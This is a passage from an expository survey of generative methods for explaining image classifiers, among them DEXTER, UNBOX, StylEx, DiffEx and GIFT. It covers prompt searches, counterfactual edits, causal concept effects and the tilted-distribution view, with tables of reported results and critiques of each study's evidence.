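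This added reward greatly improved the prompts. The researchers generated 100 pictures from each finished prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target class. For prompts with several blanks, the average over 30 classes rose from 12 without the reward to 75 with it, and for prompts with a single blank it rose from 24 to 44. DEXTER thus owes much of its success to a running record of which words score well, which requires the classifier's output but not its gradient.

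A prompt with several words can work better than a prompt with one. The toy classifier, for example, responds only to images that contain both snow and dogs, so a prompt that names only one of them works only if the image model adds the other.

DEXTER can also maximise the activation of an internal unit. This use produced the finding that none of the robust ResNet-50's five main "dog sled" units includes a sled. The finding agrees with the human annotations, which gives it some support because the annotators worked from real photographs and DEXTER from generated pictures. But the classifier also gave the right label to 98 of 100 pictures generated from the plain prompt "a picture of a dogsled". These pictures presumably contained dogs and snow as well as sleds, so we can't tell from the count which of them the label depends on.

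Prompts made of real words may not suit some internal features. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* tested DEXTER on a feature of DINOv3, a network trained without labels. The feature seemed to respond to wing-like patterns. DEXTER's best picture reached an activation of 1.4, while DiffExplainer and two other methods reached about 15. This result covers only one feature, and the classes of an ordinary classifier are easier to find words for because they have names.

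### Which prompts produce the label

Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER's prompts with three alternatives on the robust ResNet-50. They used 30 classes. Annotators had marked all five main units as spurious for 15 of them and as core for the other 15. The table gives the average number of pictures, out of 100, that received the target label.

| Source of the prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
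|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

DEXTER's advantage over the class name is 20 points in the spurious classes and 1.5 points in the core classes. Searching for a prompt therefore helps mainly when the classifier seems to rely on something other than the object itself. Otherwise, asking for a picture of the object works almost as well.

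A low score for the class name doesn't show whether the classifier or the image model is responsible. "A picture of a puck" and "a picture of a howler monkey" never produced their labels, and "a picture of a space bar" did so 6 times out of 100. The classifier may output "puck" only when the picture includes an ice rink, but the image model may also have failed to draw a recognisable puck, and "space bar" is an ambiguous phrase. Checking whether the objects appear in the rejected pictures would help distinguish these explanations. Results also varied widely between classes, with some getting the label every time and others rarely, so an average gain of 20 points over 15 classes is not very precise.

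The researchers tested DiffExplainer using captions of its output instead of its soft prompts. Captions convert the output into ordinary words and can lose the textures and shapes that the soft prompt had found. DiffExplainer's low result of 39.8 therefore shows that these captions make poor prompts, but it doesn't measure how often the original soft prompts would have triggered the label.

### Written reports on a class

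DEXTER also produces a written report, because a list of words doesn't explain how a classifier treats a class. It collects 50 generated pictures that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini, a language model that accepts images, describes each picture in one sentence. Another instance of the same model uses the 50 captions to describe the attributes that seem to matter and concludes whether the class is biased.

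Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on classifiers that distinguish the faces of people in their twenties from those of people in their fifties. They trained one classifier on a balanced collection and another on a collection in which men were overrepresented among the younger faces and women among the older ones. They published four reports, one per age group for each classifier, and the verdict was correct in all four.

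The reasons were less accurate than the verdicts. The report on the biased classifier's younger class listed skin tone and idealised facial features before mentioning a "slight focus" on men, the bias the researchers had planted. The report on the older class mentioned the predominance of women, but also lighter skin and youthful looks. The classifier may have had these other biases, but Stable Diffusion may equally have supplied the pale or youthful faces, or the language model may tend to report such biases for any set of portraits. An auditor who didn't already know about the planted bias could not tell from the reports which claims to act on.

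The 100 crowd workers who rated the reports gave them an average of 4.0 out of 5, and a language model gave them 4.5. The instructions to both stated whether the researchers had planted a bias, so the ratings indicate whether a report states the known answer clearly but are weak evidence of whether it would lead someone to discover it.

The researchers also used the same captioning procedure to write reports from the real training photographs. These reports had an average similarity of 0.90 to DEXTER's on an automatic measure of text similarity. Both sets follow the same template and discuss the same kind of face, so high similarity is unsurprising. Comparing a report on the biased classifier with one on the balanced classifier would have shown how much of the 0.90 comes from the template.

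The researchers also tested whether the visual cues described in the reports affect the classifier. For each of the 30 ImageNet classes, a language model extracted the cues from the report, and the researchers added them to the class name to make a new prompt. The average number of pictures that received the class label rose from 64.7 to 81.1 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 7 to 25). The number rose in 20 classes, stayed the same in 7 and fell in 3. The number for "rifle" fell from 85 to 68 when the prompt added people in dark clothing and sunglasses.

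This makes it unlikely that the language model invented most of the cues, since an irrelevant cue should not help so consistently. But the gain is ambiguous in the same way as the class-name scores. For "puck", adding ice hockey play to the prompt raised the count from 0 to 79, perhaps because the classifier relies on the rink or because the image model drew a puck. For "miniskirt", the cue "women wearing miniskirts" raised the count from 19 to 100, probably just by helping the image model draw the garment. A control with other plausible phrases would have been useful. To show that a cue is spurious, the researchers would need to generate images of the cue without the object.

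The new prompts also did better than DEXTER's own prompts, which scored 75.4 on the same classes. It may therefore be better for an auditor who already knows a class's name to keep it in the prompt and search only for the context.

### Searching with probabilities alone

DiffExplainer and DEXTER compute gradients through the classifier, so they need its weights. Many commercial classifiers are available only through an online service that returns probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with written feedback from a language model.

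Suppose that the target class is "dog sled" and the current prompt is "a wolf standing in a forest". One iteration then runs as follows. An image model draws the prompt, and the classifier gives the picture a probability sₜ of, say, 0.0006. UNBOX computes two numbers,

Tₜ = sₜ − s̄ₜ₋₁ and Iₜ = max(0, 0.01 − sₜ),

where s̄ₜ₋₁ is a moving average of earlier scores. If that average is 0.0002, the trend Tₜ is 0.0004. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.0001, so UNBOX classes the trend as "up". The intensity Iₜ is 0.0094, close to its maximum, so UNBOX calls for a "strong" change. A lookup table converts "up" and "strong" into a short message: confidence has improved but is still very low, so try a very different subject and context.

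The feedback agent, a language model, receives this message along with the current prompt, the last ten prompts and their critiques, and the most successful prompts and words so far. It might suggest replacing the wolf with huskies and the forest with snow. Another agent, using the same model, applies the suggestion and returns a new prompt of at most 20 words, such as "huskies running through deep snow".

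If the next picture scores 0.4, the prompt counts as successful because the score is above the 0.01 threshold. UNBOX stores the prompt, extracts its meaningful words, draws a picture from each word alone, and keeps the five highest-scoring words so far. Because Iₜ is now zero, the next message is a request for only small adjustments. The search ends when ten pictures in a row get the target label, or after 1,000 steps. UNBOX then returns the ranked words as its description of the class.

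In an ablation on ten classes, removing the store of successful prompts and words lowered the similarity between UNBOX's words and the true class names from 0.90 to 0.50. Also removing the intensity signal did not change this similarity further, but it lowered the similarity to words in captions of training photographs from 0.60 to 0.30.

Scoring each word on its own works poorly when a classifier responds to combinations. In the toy classifier, snow alone scores 0, dogs alone score 0 and a sled alone scores 1. If the image model drew exactly what each word names, UNBOX would rank "sled" first, although the sled never alters a decision. In practice, an image model asked for huskies may well add snow, which would correct the ranking by accident. The final list of words omits the combination, which is preserved in the stored prompts.

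The words that UNBOX found for ResNet-50's "snorkel" class, and the pictures that triggered it, pointed to water, waves and marine animals. In a vision transformer, ordinary typing scenes triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. Carnemolla and colleagues argue that a description may differ from the class name because the classifier is biased, so low similarity to the name isn't necessarily a failure. They are right, but this also means that similarity to the name cannot confirm a bias that UNBOX finds.

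UNBOX works poorly when the evidence is hard to put into words. For example, many "howler monkey" photographs contain dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes. Changing the prompt barely affects the score, so the trend in scores is mostly noise and the search has no clear direction to follow.

### Using the words to retrain a classifier

If the words identify a real shortcut, they should help to remove it. Both studies tested this on two standard datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst, such as blond men or waterbirds on land.

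DEXTER ran four times per class, excluding the words it had already found. For landbirds it returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for waterbirds "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". For blond hair it returned "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". None of the eight Waterbirds words names a bird. The classifier has only two classes, so it must assign even an empty seascape to one of them, but the fact that it assigns "waterbird" shows the background's effect on the prediction.

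UNBOX started with a prompt such as "a picture of a bird". A captioning model then listed details of the high-scoring generated pictures. The most frequent details included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

In both studies, CLIP compared the words with every training photograph. If a landbird photograph was closer to the waterbird words, the program put it in the group of landbirds on water. The researchers then trained a new classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

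The table compares the results with those of other methods. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong. Bias-to-Text (B2T) finds keywords in captions of misclassified photographs, and LADDER uses a language model to propose biases from low-confidence predictions.

| Method | CelebA, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7 | 62.6 |
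| Just Train Twice | 81.5 | 83.8 |
| DRO with true group labels | 90.0 | 89.9 |
| DRO with B2T keywords | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| LADDER | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| DRO with DEXTER words | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| DRO with UNBOX words | 90.0 | 88.6 |

DEXTER and UNBOX find the words without any photographs, but the rest of the procedure uses the whole labelled training set, first to sort the photographs and then to train on them. Both studies list their methods as using no data, which is true only of the step that discovers the bias. An auditor with access only to an online service could learn that a bird classifier relies on water, but could not retrain it.

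The large improvement over ordinary training comes from DRO together with a reasonable grouping. The last five methods differ too little to rank. DRO with the true labels varied by about 1.5 points between runs on CelebA, and it scored slightly below DRO with DEXTER's guessed groups, which is unlikely to mean that the guessed groups are better. The results suggest that words found without data sort the photographs about as well as words found with data.

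These are also easy cases, because the shortcuts in both datasets are familiar and have simple names. Someone who suspected that a Waterbirds classifier relied on the background could have written "sea" and "woods" without running a search. Even so, two of DEXTER's four words for blond hair ("person" and "head") don't point to the shortcut. A harder test would use a bias that the researchers didn't know about in advance.

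Retraining also lowers average accuracy. With DEXTER's words, it fell from 94.9% to 91.7% on CelebA and from 97.3% to 92.0% on Waterbirds. A classifier that no longer uses the background misclassifies some photographs where the background was a reliable guide.

### What the searches cost

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier for each photograph. The prompt searches run an image model at every step, and DiffExplainer and DEXTER also pass gradients back through it. In tests from *A Distributional View*, DiffExplainer took 217 seconds per picture and about 26 gigabytes of memory on a high-end H100 graphics processor. MACO, which uses no learned generator, took 48 seconds and under 8 gigabytes.

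DEXTER takes about ten minutes to find a prompt for one class, then about 15 seconds to generate 100 pictures and write the report. UNBOX takes about 15 seconds per step on two H100s, because each step runs an image model and calls a large language model twice. A search that uses all 1,000 steps takes a little over four hours, although many searches should stop earlier.

Explaining a class with heatmaps requires many maps and some way to summarise them, so a single heatmap is not the right comparison. Methods that rely on photographs can also be slow. Scanning all of ImageNet for the photographs that most activate one feature took 4,252 seconds in the same tests, longer than DEXTER needs for a class, though one scan could serve many features. At these speeds, explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week with DEXTER and up to 174 days with UNBOX on a single pair of processors,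 so an auditor would normally have to choose which classes to examine.

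## Generating edits that change the decision, and generalising from them

A prompt search finds pictures that trigger a label, but it doesn't isolate which of their contents the label depends on. A more direct test is to take a picture the classifier has already labelled and change it as little as possible until the label changes. The resulting counterfactual image explains only one decision, so researchers have developed several ways to draw conclusions about the class from many edits.

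### What a counterfactual image minimises

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, describe the usual objective. The method looks for an edited image x̃ that minimises

L(x̃) = f(x̃) + λ d(x, x̃),

where x is the original picture, f is a score that is positive for the current class and negative for the other, d measures how different the two pictures look to a person, and λ sets the balance. Lowering f pushes the picture across the decision boundary, while d keeps the rest of it as it was.

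Taken literally, the formula allows adversarial noise. In the linear classifier described earlier, faint changes spread over 10,000 pixels moved the logit by 10, which is enough to reverse many decisions. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining in Style* that such changes make poor explanations because people usually can't interpret them. Replacing a photograph of a cat with an arbitrary photograph of a dog is also a poor explanation, because it changes everything at once. Most counterfactual methods therefore accept only images that a generative model can produce, so "minimal" means the smallest change the model can produce.

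The toy dog sled classifier scores 4sh + k and accepts a picture at 3 or more. The smallest edit that makes it reject a full picture is to remove either the snow or the dogs, and a search will return whichever edit is easier to draw.

A counterfactual image is faithful in a narrow sense, because the classifier does label the original and edited images differently. But it covers only one image, and it may have several explanations. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a red metal ball that turns brown. The classifier may be responding to red objects, red metal objects, brown objects or brown metal objects, and the pair of images isn't enough to determine which. The edit may also include changes that didn't affect the decision, and most methods don't separate these from the changes that did.

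### Edits that work on many pictures

Lang and colleagues looked for edits that have a similar effect on many images. Their method, StylEx, uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates an image from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one recognisable attribute, such as whether a cat's mouth is open.

An ordinary GAN may never learn to generate the details that a particular classifier relies on, so StylEx trains a separate GAN for each classifier. An encoder turns a photograph into a code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from that code and the classifier's output. The training penalises any difference between the classifier's output on the original and the rebuilt version.

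To explain the class "dog", a program then takes pictures that the classifier labels "cat". It moves each style coordinate up and down in every picture and records the average change in the "dog" logit. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise, sets aside the pictures on which that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. Setting pictures aside can reveal less common evidence that an average over all the pictures might hide.

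Lang and colleagues measured how often changing up to ten of the selected attributes reversed the classifier's decision on 1,000 pictures. They repeated the test with a GAN trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | StylEx (%) | GAN trained without the classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Perceived age | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Cat or dog | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7 | 18.9 |
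| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.2 | 58.2 |
| Retinal disease | 100 | 0.0 |

Including the classifier in the training made little difference for faces, but it was essential for retinal scans, where a GAN trained without it generated only healthy eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that reversing 94% of the decisions took 40 attributes, which is a lot for a summary of a class.

The attributes were easy to recognise. Everyone who described the top attribute for perceived age in a few words mentioned glasses. Lang and colleagues stress that such an edit changes the classifier's output but need not reflect anything true about the label. Putting on glasses doesn't make anyone older, so this attribute may reveal a bias in the training data.

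For a single picture, StylEx can also combine attributes greedily, adding the most influential change at each step until the decision reverses. Interactions between attributes can mislead this search, as they mislead gradient ascent on the toy classifier. Both methods add the sled first when they start from an empty picture.

Sobieski and Biecek's method needs only the classifier's outputs and doesn't require training a generator for each classifier. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, which describes an image by a short code, typically 512 numbers, and a noise pattern that fixes small details such as the arrangement of individual hairs. The method randomly perturbs one photograph's code, decodes the results, and records each new image's classifier score and visual distance from the original. A small proxy network learns to predict the score and distance from the code. The proxy's gradient gives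 a direction that should reduce the counterfactual loss, and its second derivatives give further directions. For each new picture, the method tries several step sizes along a direction and keeps the best.

The gradient direction found from one photograph could reverse the classifier's decisions across an entire dataset. The additional directions transferred less widely but produced more varied edits. The method outperformed the best earlier method that worked without access to the classifier's internals on a set of celebrity faces. Sobieski and Biecek also demonstrated it on chest X-rays.

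The toy classifier suggests when a direction will transfer. At the full picture, its gradient is positive for all three features, so a large enough step in that direction adds all three to any picture and gets it accepted. At a picture of bare snow, the gradient is zero for snow, so a step in that direction adds only dogs and a sled, and the result is accepted only if the picture already had snow. A direction that works on every picture may therefore combine several changes, and someone has to watch the pictures change and name what changed.

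*Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that splits every image into two codes. A code of eight numbers is meant to hold the information related to the class, and a much larger code holds everything specific to the individual image. During training, a program pairs images from different classes, swaps their class codes and decodes the results. A decoded image is penalised if it looks unreal or does not belong to the new class. The program then swaps the codes back and checks that the original images return. If class information remains in the larger code, the swap tends to produce a mixture of both classes that fails these tests.

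Xie and colleagues tested the exchange on new pictures from five datasets, four medical and one of faces. The classifier gave the intended label to between 88.8% and 98.5% of the decoded pictures, compared with between 15.7% and 82.2% for an earlier method with a similar design. A user can also move the class code along a line through the eight-number space from one class to another, keeping the individual code fixed, and watch one retinal scan gradually develop signs of disease.

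The high success rates show that the class code contains enough to change the label, but some of what it contains may not matter to the classifier. The class judgements used in training can come from a separate network that learns the true labels, and the code may then describe differences between the classes that the classifier ignores. If most dog sled photographs contain sleds, exchanging class codes would probably add or remove sleds along with the snow and dogs, even for the toy classifier.

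### Ranking attributes that already have names

StylEx, global directions and class association embedding all leave people to name the changes. DiffEx, from Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, starts with the names. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, looks at a few pictures from a domain and writes a hierarchy of attributes. For birds, "beak" leads to "beak shape" and then to "hooked" or "curved". A diffusion-based editor applies an attribute s to N pictures, and the program measures its influence on the logit C for class y. The version that Kazimi and colleagues published in 2025 defines this as

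I(s) = |(1/N) Σᵢ C(g(xᵢ, s), y) − (1/N) Σᵢ C(xᵢ, y)|,

where g(xᵢ, s) is the edited picture. Because the formula averages before taking the absolute value, opposite effects cancel. An attribute that adds 2 to the logit in half the pictures and subtracts 2 in the other half would get a score of zero. The 2024 version gives a formula that takes the absolute value for each picture first, so the same attribute would get a score of 2.

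Testing every combination of attributes would take too long, so DiffEx uses a form of beam search. It keeps the most influential broad categories, adds more specific attributes from the next level, and retains a new combination only if it has more influence than the one it came from.

A classifier of perceived age rated faces as older when they had glasses or facial hair, and a Balbo beard had a larger effect than a full beard. Adding a collar made a cat-or-dog classifier much more likely to answer "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that collars were more common on dogs in the training photographs. They also found that some edits had a larger effect together than separately. For example, changing lip colour or eye makeup alone hardly affected perceived age, but changing both made a face seem significantly younger.

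The search can still miss a combination whose parts do nothing alone. If every test picture for the toy classifier showed an empty landscape, adding only snow or only dogs would have no influence. DiffEx would drop both at the start and never try them together. Including some pictures that already contain dogs would solve this.

In a user study, 35 people looked at original and edited pictures of birds and chose, from four options, the attribute that explained the edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. But the DiffEx display included the name of the attribute, while the others showed only the edited picture or a heatmap over it. The study measures how clearly each display communicates an edit, so its result would be the same even if the classifier ignored the attribute.

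### From edited pairs to proposed rules

DiffEx can test only the attributes that its vision-language model lists in advance. GIFT, a four-stage method by Zablocki and colleagues, instead uses counterfactual images to find candidate attributes and then tests them with separate edits.

GIFT first uses a counterfactual method to edit each of about 100 pictures until the classifier assigns a different label. A vision-language model then describes the differences between each original and its edited version, for example that the leftmost lane was clear and now contains a taxi. A language model takes all these descriptions, together with the direction of each change in label, and proposes a short list of rules. It receives the classes only as 0 and 1, so it can't infer the rules from the class names. Finally, GIFT tests each rule on other pictures.

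Combining many pairs helps resolve the ambiguity of any one of them. Several rules could explain why turning a red metal ball brown changes the label, but if a red rubber ball can turn brown without changing the label, "red metal object" becomes more likely than "red object". The language model can also ignore descriptions that do not recur, including changes that the captioner invented.

The tests begin with a cheap filter. A model that answers questions about pictures records whether the concept c is present in each one, and GIFT computes

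DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c),

where I(c; y) is the mutual information between the concept and the classifier's label, and H(c) is the entropy of the concept's presence. The ratio is 1 if the label reveals whether the concept is present and 0 if the two are unrelated. In the experiments on faces and driving scenes, GIFT measured causal effects only for concepts that reached 15%.

This filter can remove a rare cause. Suppose a red flag appears in 1% of pictures and always triggers the label, and half of all pictures receive that label. The flag would score about 12%, so GIFT would drop it.

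### Measuring the effect of a concept

A concept that passes the filter may only accompany the real cause. To check, GIFT uses an image editor to add the concept to pictures that lack it and remove it from pictures that contain it. Let M(x) be 1 if the classifier assigns the class to picture x and 0 otherwise, and write x⁺ᶜ and x⁻ᶜ for the picture after adding or removing c. The effect on one picture is

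M(x⁺ᶜ) − M(x) if c was absent, and M(x) − M(x⁻ᶜ) if c was present.

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average over all the pictures. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the concept tends to produce the class.

The table works this out for four toy pictures, written (s, h, k) for snow, dogs and sled.

| Picture | Decision | Decision after changing snow | Effect of snow | Decision after changing sled | Effect of sled |
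|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The causal concept effect is 3/4 for snow and 0 for the sled. In the last picture, removing the snow changes nothing because there are no dogs. The effect therefore depends on the pictures as well as the classifier. For snow, it would be 1 if every picture contained dogs and 0 if none did.

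Editing also distinguishes features that cause the classifier's decision from features that merely occur alongside them. In a collection where half the pictures contain snow, dogs and a sled and the other half contain none of them, the sled would pass the correlation filter with a score of 1. But its causal concept effect would be 0, compared with 0.5 for snow.

GIFT's other measure is the probability of necessary and sufficient cause (PNS). For class 1, it is estimated as

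PNS = (1/n)(A + B),

where n is the number of pictures, A counts the pictures that contain the concept and leave class 1 when the editor removes it, and B counts the pictures that lack the concept and enter class 1 when the editor adds it. With two classes, CaCE equals PNS for class 1 minus PNS for class 0. A gap between CaCE and PNS for class 1 therefore means that some edits had the opposite effect to the one the rule predicts.

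*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) had already scored necessity and sufficiency separately. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing an attribute from a picture that has it reverses a positive decision. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the attribute to a picture that lacks it reverses a negative decision. For snow in the four toy pictures, both probabilities are 1. GIFT weights each by the share of pictures to which it applies, so the combined score is (2/4) × 1 + (1/4) × 1 = 0.75. The sufficiency score is based on a single picture that already contains dogs, so it doesn't make snow a sufficient reason in the strict sense of Bassan and colleagues.

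### Recovering hidden rules

Zablocki and colleagues first tested GIFT on classifiers whose rules they knew. They trained 12 classifiers on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects of different colours and materials. There were two classifiers for each of six rules, such as "contains a purple object" or "contains a yellow rubber object". All were at least 96% accurate.

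GIFT ranked the true rule first in 11 of the 12 cases. For one "cyan object" classifier, the true rule had a causal concept effect of 62.2%, ahead of "cyan metal object" at 50.9% and "cyan rubber object" at 47.6%. GIFT failed on the classifier for red metal objects. The language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately, with effects of 42.9% and 11.6%. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the effect rose to 61.6%.

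The descriptions of differences were essential. When a captioner described each picture separately and the language model had to find the contrast itself, the model proposed the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers. With descriptions of the differences, as few as three pairs could be enough to find the rule.

In these experiments, the causal concept effect is useful for comparing rules but greatly understates how much each classifier depends on its rule. A classifier that follows the rule "contains a metal object" almost perfectly should change its answer nearly every time an editor adds the first metal object or removes the last one, so the effect should be close to 100%. For the true rules that GIFT found, it ranged from 24.2% to 71.7%. Most of the shortfall presumably comes from failed edits or from errors in deciding which objects were present.

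### Weak causes of "Old"

The next classifier labels celebrity faces "Old" or "Young" by an unknown rule. GIFT's language model proposed 27 concepts, including a detailed background and a low camera angle, and six passed the correlation filter. The researchers then combined some of these by hand.

| Concept for "Old" | PNS (%) | CaCE (%) | Correlation, DI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 16.0 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
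| Forehead wrinkles | 7.0 | 6.5 | 26.4 |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 7.0 | 6.5 | 20.7 |
| Receding hairline | 5.0 | 2.0 | 29.9 |
| Drooping eyelids | 4.0 | 2.5 | 15.4 |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.5 | 3.0 | 28.1 |
| Glasses and both kinds of wrinkles | 28.9 | 26.8 | 65.6 |
| Glasses and forehead wrinkles | 27.6 | 24.1 | 59.6 |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 25.4 | 24.6 | 61.4 |

A receding hairline has the strongest correlation of any single concept but one of the weakest effects. Glasses have the strongest effect, despite a correlation only just above the threshold. An explanation based on correlation alone would have wrongly ranked a receding hairline above glasses.

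Zablocki and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't rely heavily on any single attribute and that combinations describe it better. The table supports this, but it shows little sign of an interaction like the one between snow and dogs. Glasses and a receding hairline score 25.4% together, while their separate scores add up to 21%. Glasses with both kinds of wrinkles score slightly less than the sum of their separate scores. The classifier may just be adding up many small pieces of evidence. Even the strongest combination reverses fewer than a third of the decisions, so most of what produces "Old" remains unexplained, unless the edits were again too weak to reverse more.

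### A planted bias in driving scenes

The third test used a classifier that decides from a dashboard view whether a car can turn right. Its developers had deliberately trained it to answer "cannot turn right" when there were vehicles on the left, which should be irrelevant.

GIFT produced three strong explanations for "cannot turn right". Dense traffic had a causal concept effect of 51%, dense traffic in the left lane 45%, and dense traffic close to the car 27%. The planted bias, traffic in the left lane, therefore ranks second. The top explanation looks harmless but may score highly because of the same bias, since an editor that adds dense traffic will often put vehicles on the left. Adding traffic only on the right would have helped to separate the two.

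Zablocki and colleagues compared this result with what happens when parts of the method are missing.

| Source of the explanation | Was the bias found? |
|---|---|
| People inspecting pictures and the classifier's answers | No |
| A language model guessing likely biases | No |
| Counterfactual images with separate captions | No |
| People inspecting counterfactual images | By 65% of them |
| GIFT | Yes |

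The language model that had to guess suggested rush hour, weather and bicycle lanes, which are sensible but have nothing to do with this classifier. This is good evidence that the edits revealed something neither people nor a language model would easily have guessed. Most people could find the bias from the edited pictures alone, so the later stages mainly made the bias easier to notice.

The comparison with separate captions is less clear because GIFT's captioner, unlike the model that wrote the separate captions, received one hand-written example of how to describe a pair of driving scenes. The first line of that example describes a car blocking the left lane. The researchers chose the picture at random, but it may still have encouraged the captioner to mention left lanes. Repeating GIFT with a different example would show how much this mattered. GIFT also needed at least 20 pairs to find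 the bias reliably, many more than in the simple CLEVR scenes.

### Imperfect edits and missing hypotheses

All of these tests depend on the edit changing only the named concept. Suppose an editor adds a sled to a picture of dogs on grass and also covers the ground with snow, because sleds and snow usually appear together. The toy classifier will now accept the picture because of the snow, but the test result will make the sled look responsible.

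Such spillover is common. Fifty people rated how well DiffEx's edits avoided unrelated changes, and the average was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that unintended changes may affect the classifier's score. Alipour and colleagues also found that other attributes changed along with the intended one, but they regard this as realistic because attributes of real faces tend to vary together. That is reasonable for predicting how the classifier will treat real people who differ in the attribute, but it makes it harder to tell which attribute the classifier uses.

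The gap between GIFT's two measures gives a partial check for accidental changes. For glasses, the gap is 4.5 percentage points, so in about 9 of the 200 faces, adding glasses made the classifier answer "Young" or removing them made it answer "Old". Some of these reversals may come from accidental changes to the skin or hair, but the effect of glasses could also differ between faces. The check does not detect an accidental change that always pushes the score in the expected direction, such as snow that appears when a sled is added. A more convincing check would compare the edit with a control edit to the same region, such as redrawing the ground without adding a sled.

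GIFT tests only the concepts that reach its final stage, so each earlier component limits what it can discover. The captioner for CLEVR could not describe changes in shape or size, so the researchers left out rules that depended on them. The 11 successes out of 12 therefore apply only to rules about colour and material. The counterfactual method used for faces can't assess the importance of an object's position, which is why the researchers chose a different one for driving scenes. DiffEx has a similar limit, because its list of attributes may omit something important in a specialised field.

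Defenders of GIFT can reply that its final stage catches many errors made by the earlier ones. A false description may lead to a false rule, but the rule will rank low if adding and removing the concept has no effect on the classifier's decision. So it makes sense for the language model to propose many rules, as Zablocki and colleagues recommend, and users can add suspicions of their own. Zablocki and colleagues also suggest combining several counterfactual methods to widen the range of edits. They tried having a language model refine the rules automatically, using the measured effects as feedback, but their first attempts were unsatisfactory, and a person still had to find the right combination.

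## What the generator adds and what it hides

In a generative probe, the classifier's score guides the search, but the image model also shapes every picture. If all the pictures for "dog sled" show snow, the classifier may respond to snow, or the image model may rarely draw a dog team without it. The pictures alone can't show which explanation is right. This ambiguity is the main objection to generative probing, and it applies to synthesised images, prompts and edits.

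### The tilted distribution

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* puts both sources into one formula. Let p(x) be the probability that the generator draws picture x when nothing steers it, and let s(x) be the score under study. The study's ideal explanation is a whole distribution of pictures:

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z.

Here β sets how much the score counts, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0, q is the generator's ordinary output distribution. As β rises, q gives more probability to pictures with high scores.

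The formula solves a precise problem. Among all distributions whose average score is at least some target m, the tilted one is closest to p. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(r‖p), which is the average of log(r(x)/p(x)) over pictures drawn from r. For any distribution r,

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + βEᵣ[s(x)] − log Z.

If β is set so that q's average score is m, then KL(q‖p) = βm − log Z. For any r that meets the target, KL(r‖p) exceeds this by at least KL(r‖q). Since a KL divergence is never negative, no such r is closer to p than q is.

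If s is the logarithm of the class probability and β is 1, the formula reduces to the Bayes' rule decomposition behind Plug and Play Generative Networks.

### One classifier, two generators

The toy classifier, with its score of 4sh + k, shows how much p matters. Suppose that one generator includes a sled in 80% of its scenes with snow and dogs, and another includes one in 20%. With β = 1, a scene with a sled gets a weight of e⁵ and a scene without one gets e⁴. Among the tilted snow-and-dog samples, the share with a sled is

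0.8e⁵ / (0.8e⁵ + 0.2e⁴) ≈ 0.92

for the first generator, and about 0.40 for the second. Someone who saw only the first set would probably conclude that the classifier looks for sleds, and someone who saw only the second might conclude the opposite. The classifier is the same.

The reverse confusion can also happen. A classifier with the score 5shk gives 5 points when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, so the sled is necessary for any points.

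| Sleds in the generator's ordinary snow-and-dog scenes | After tilting by 4sh + k | After tilting by 5shk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 40% | 97% |

It would be hard to tell 92% from 97% in a few dozen pictures, even though the 92% comes from a classifier that never needs the sled and the 97% from one that always does.

Odds are more useful than percentages because tilting multiplies the odds of a sled by exp(βΔ), where Δ is how much the sled changes the score. For 4sh + k this factor is 2.7 with either generator, and for 5shk it is 148. An auditor can therefore cancel out the generator's own tendencies by drawing a second sample with the steering switched off and comparing the odds.

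This control works only if the generator can draw both kinds of scene, because no score can raise a probability of zero. The comparison must also hold the rest of the scene fixed. If spectators mostly appear with dog teams in snow, tilting the generator towards dog teams will also produce more spectators, even if they don't affect the classifier's score.

Aggregated attribution maps also depend on a prior, which is the collection of photographs. But a developer usually wants to know about a particular kind of photograph, and has much less reason to care how often Stable Diffusion generates sleds.

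### Peaks, thresholds and prompts

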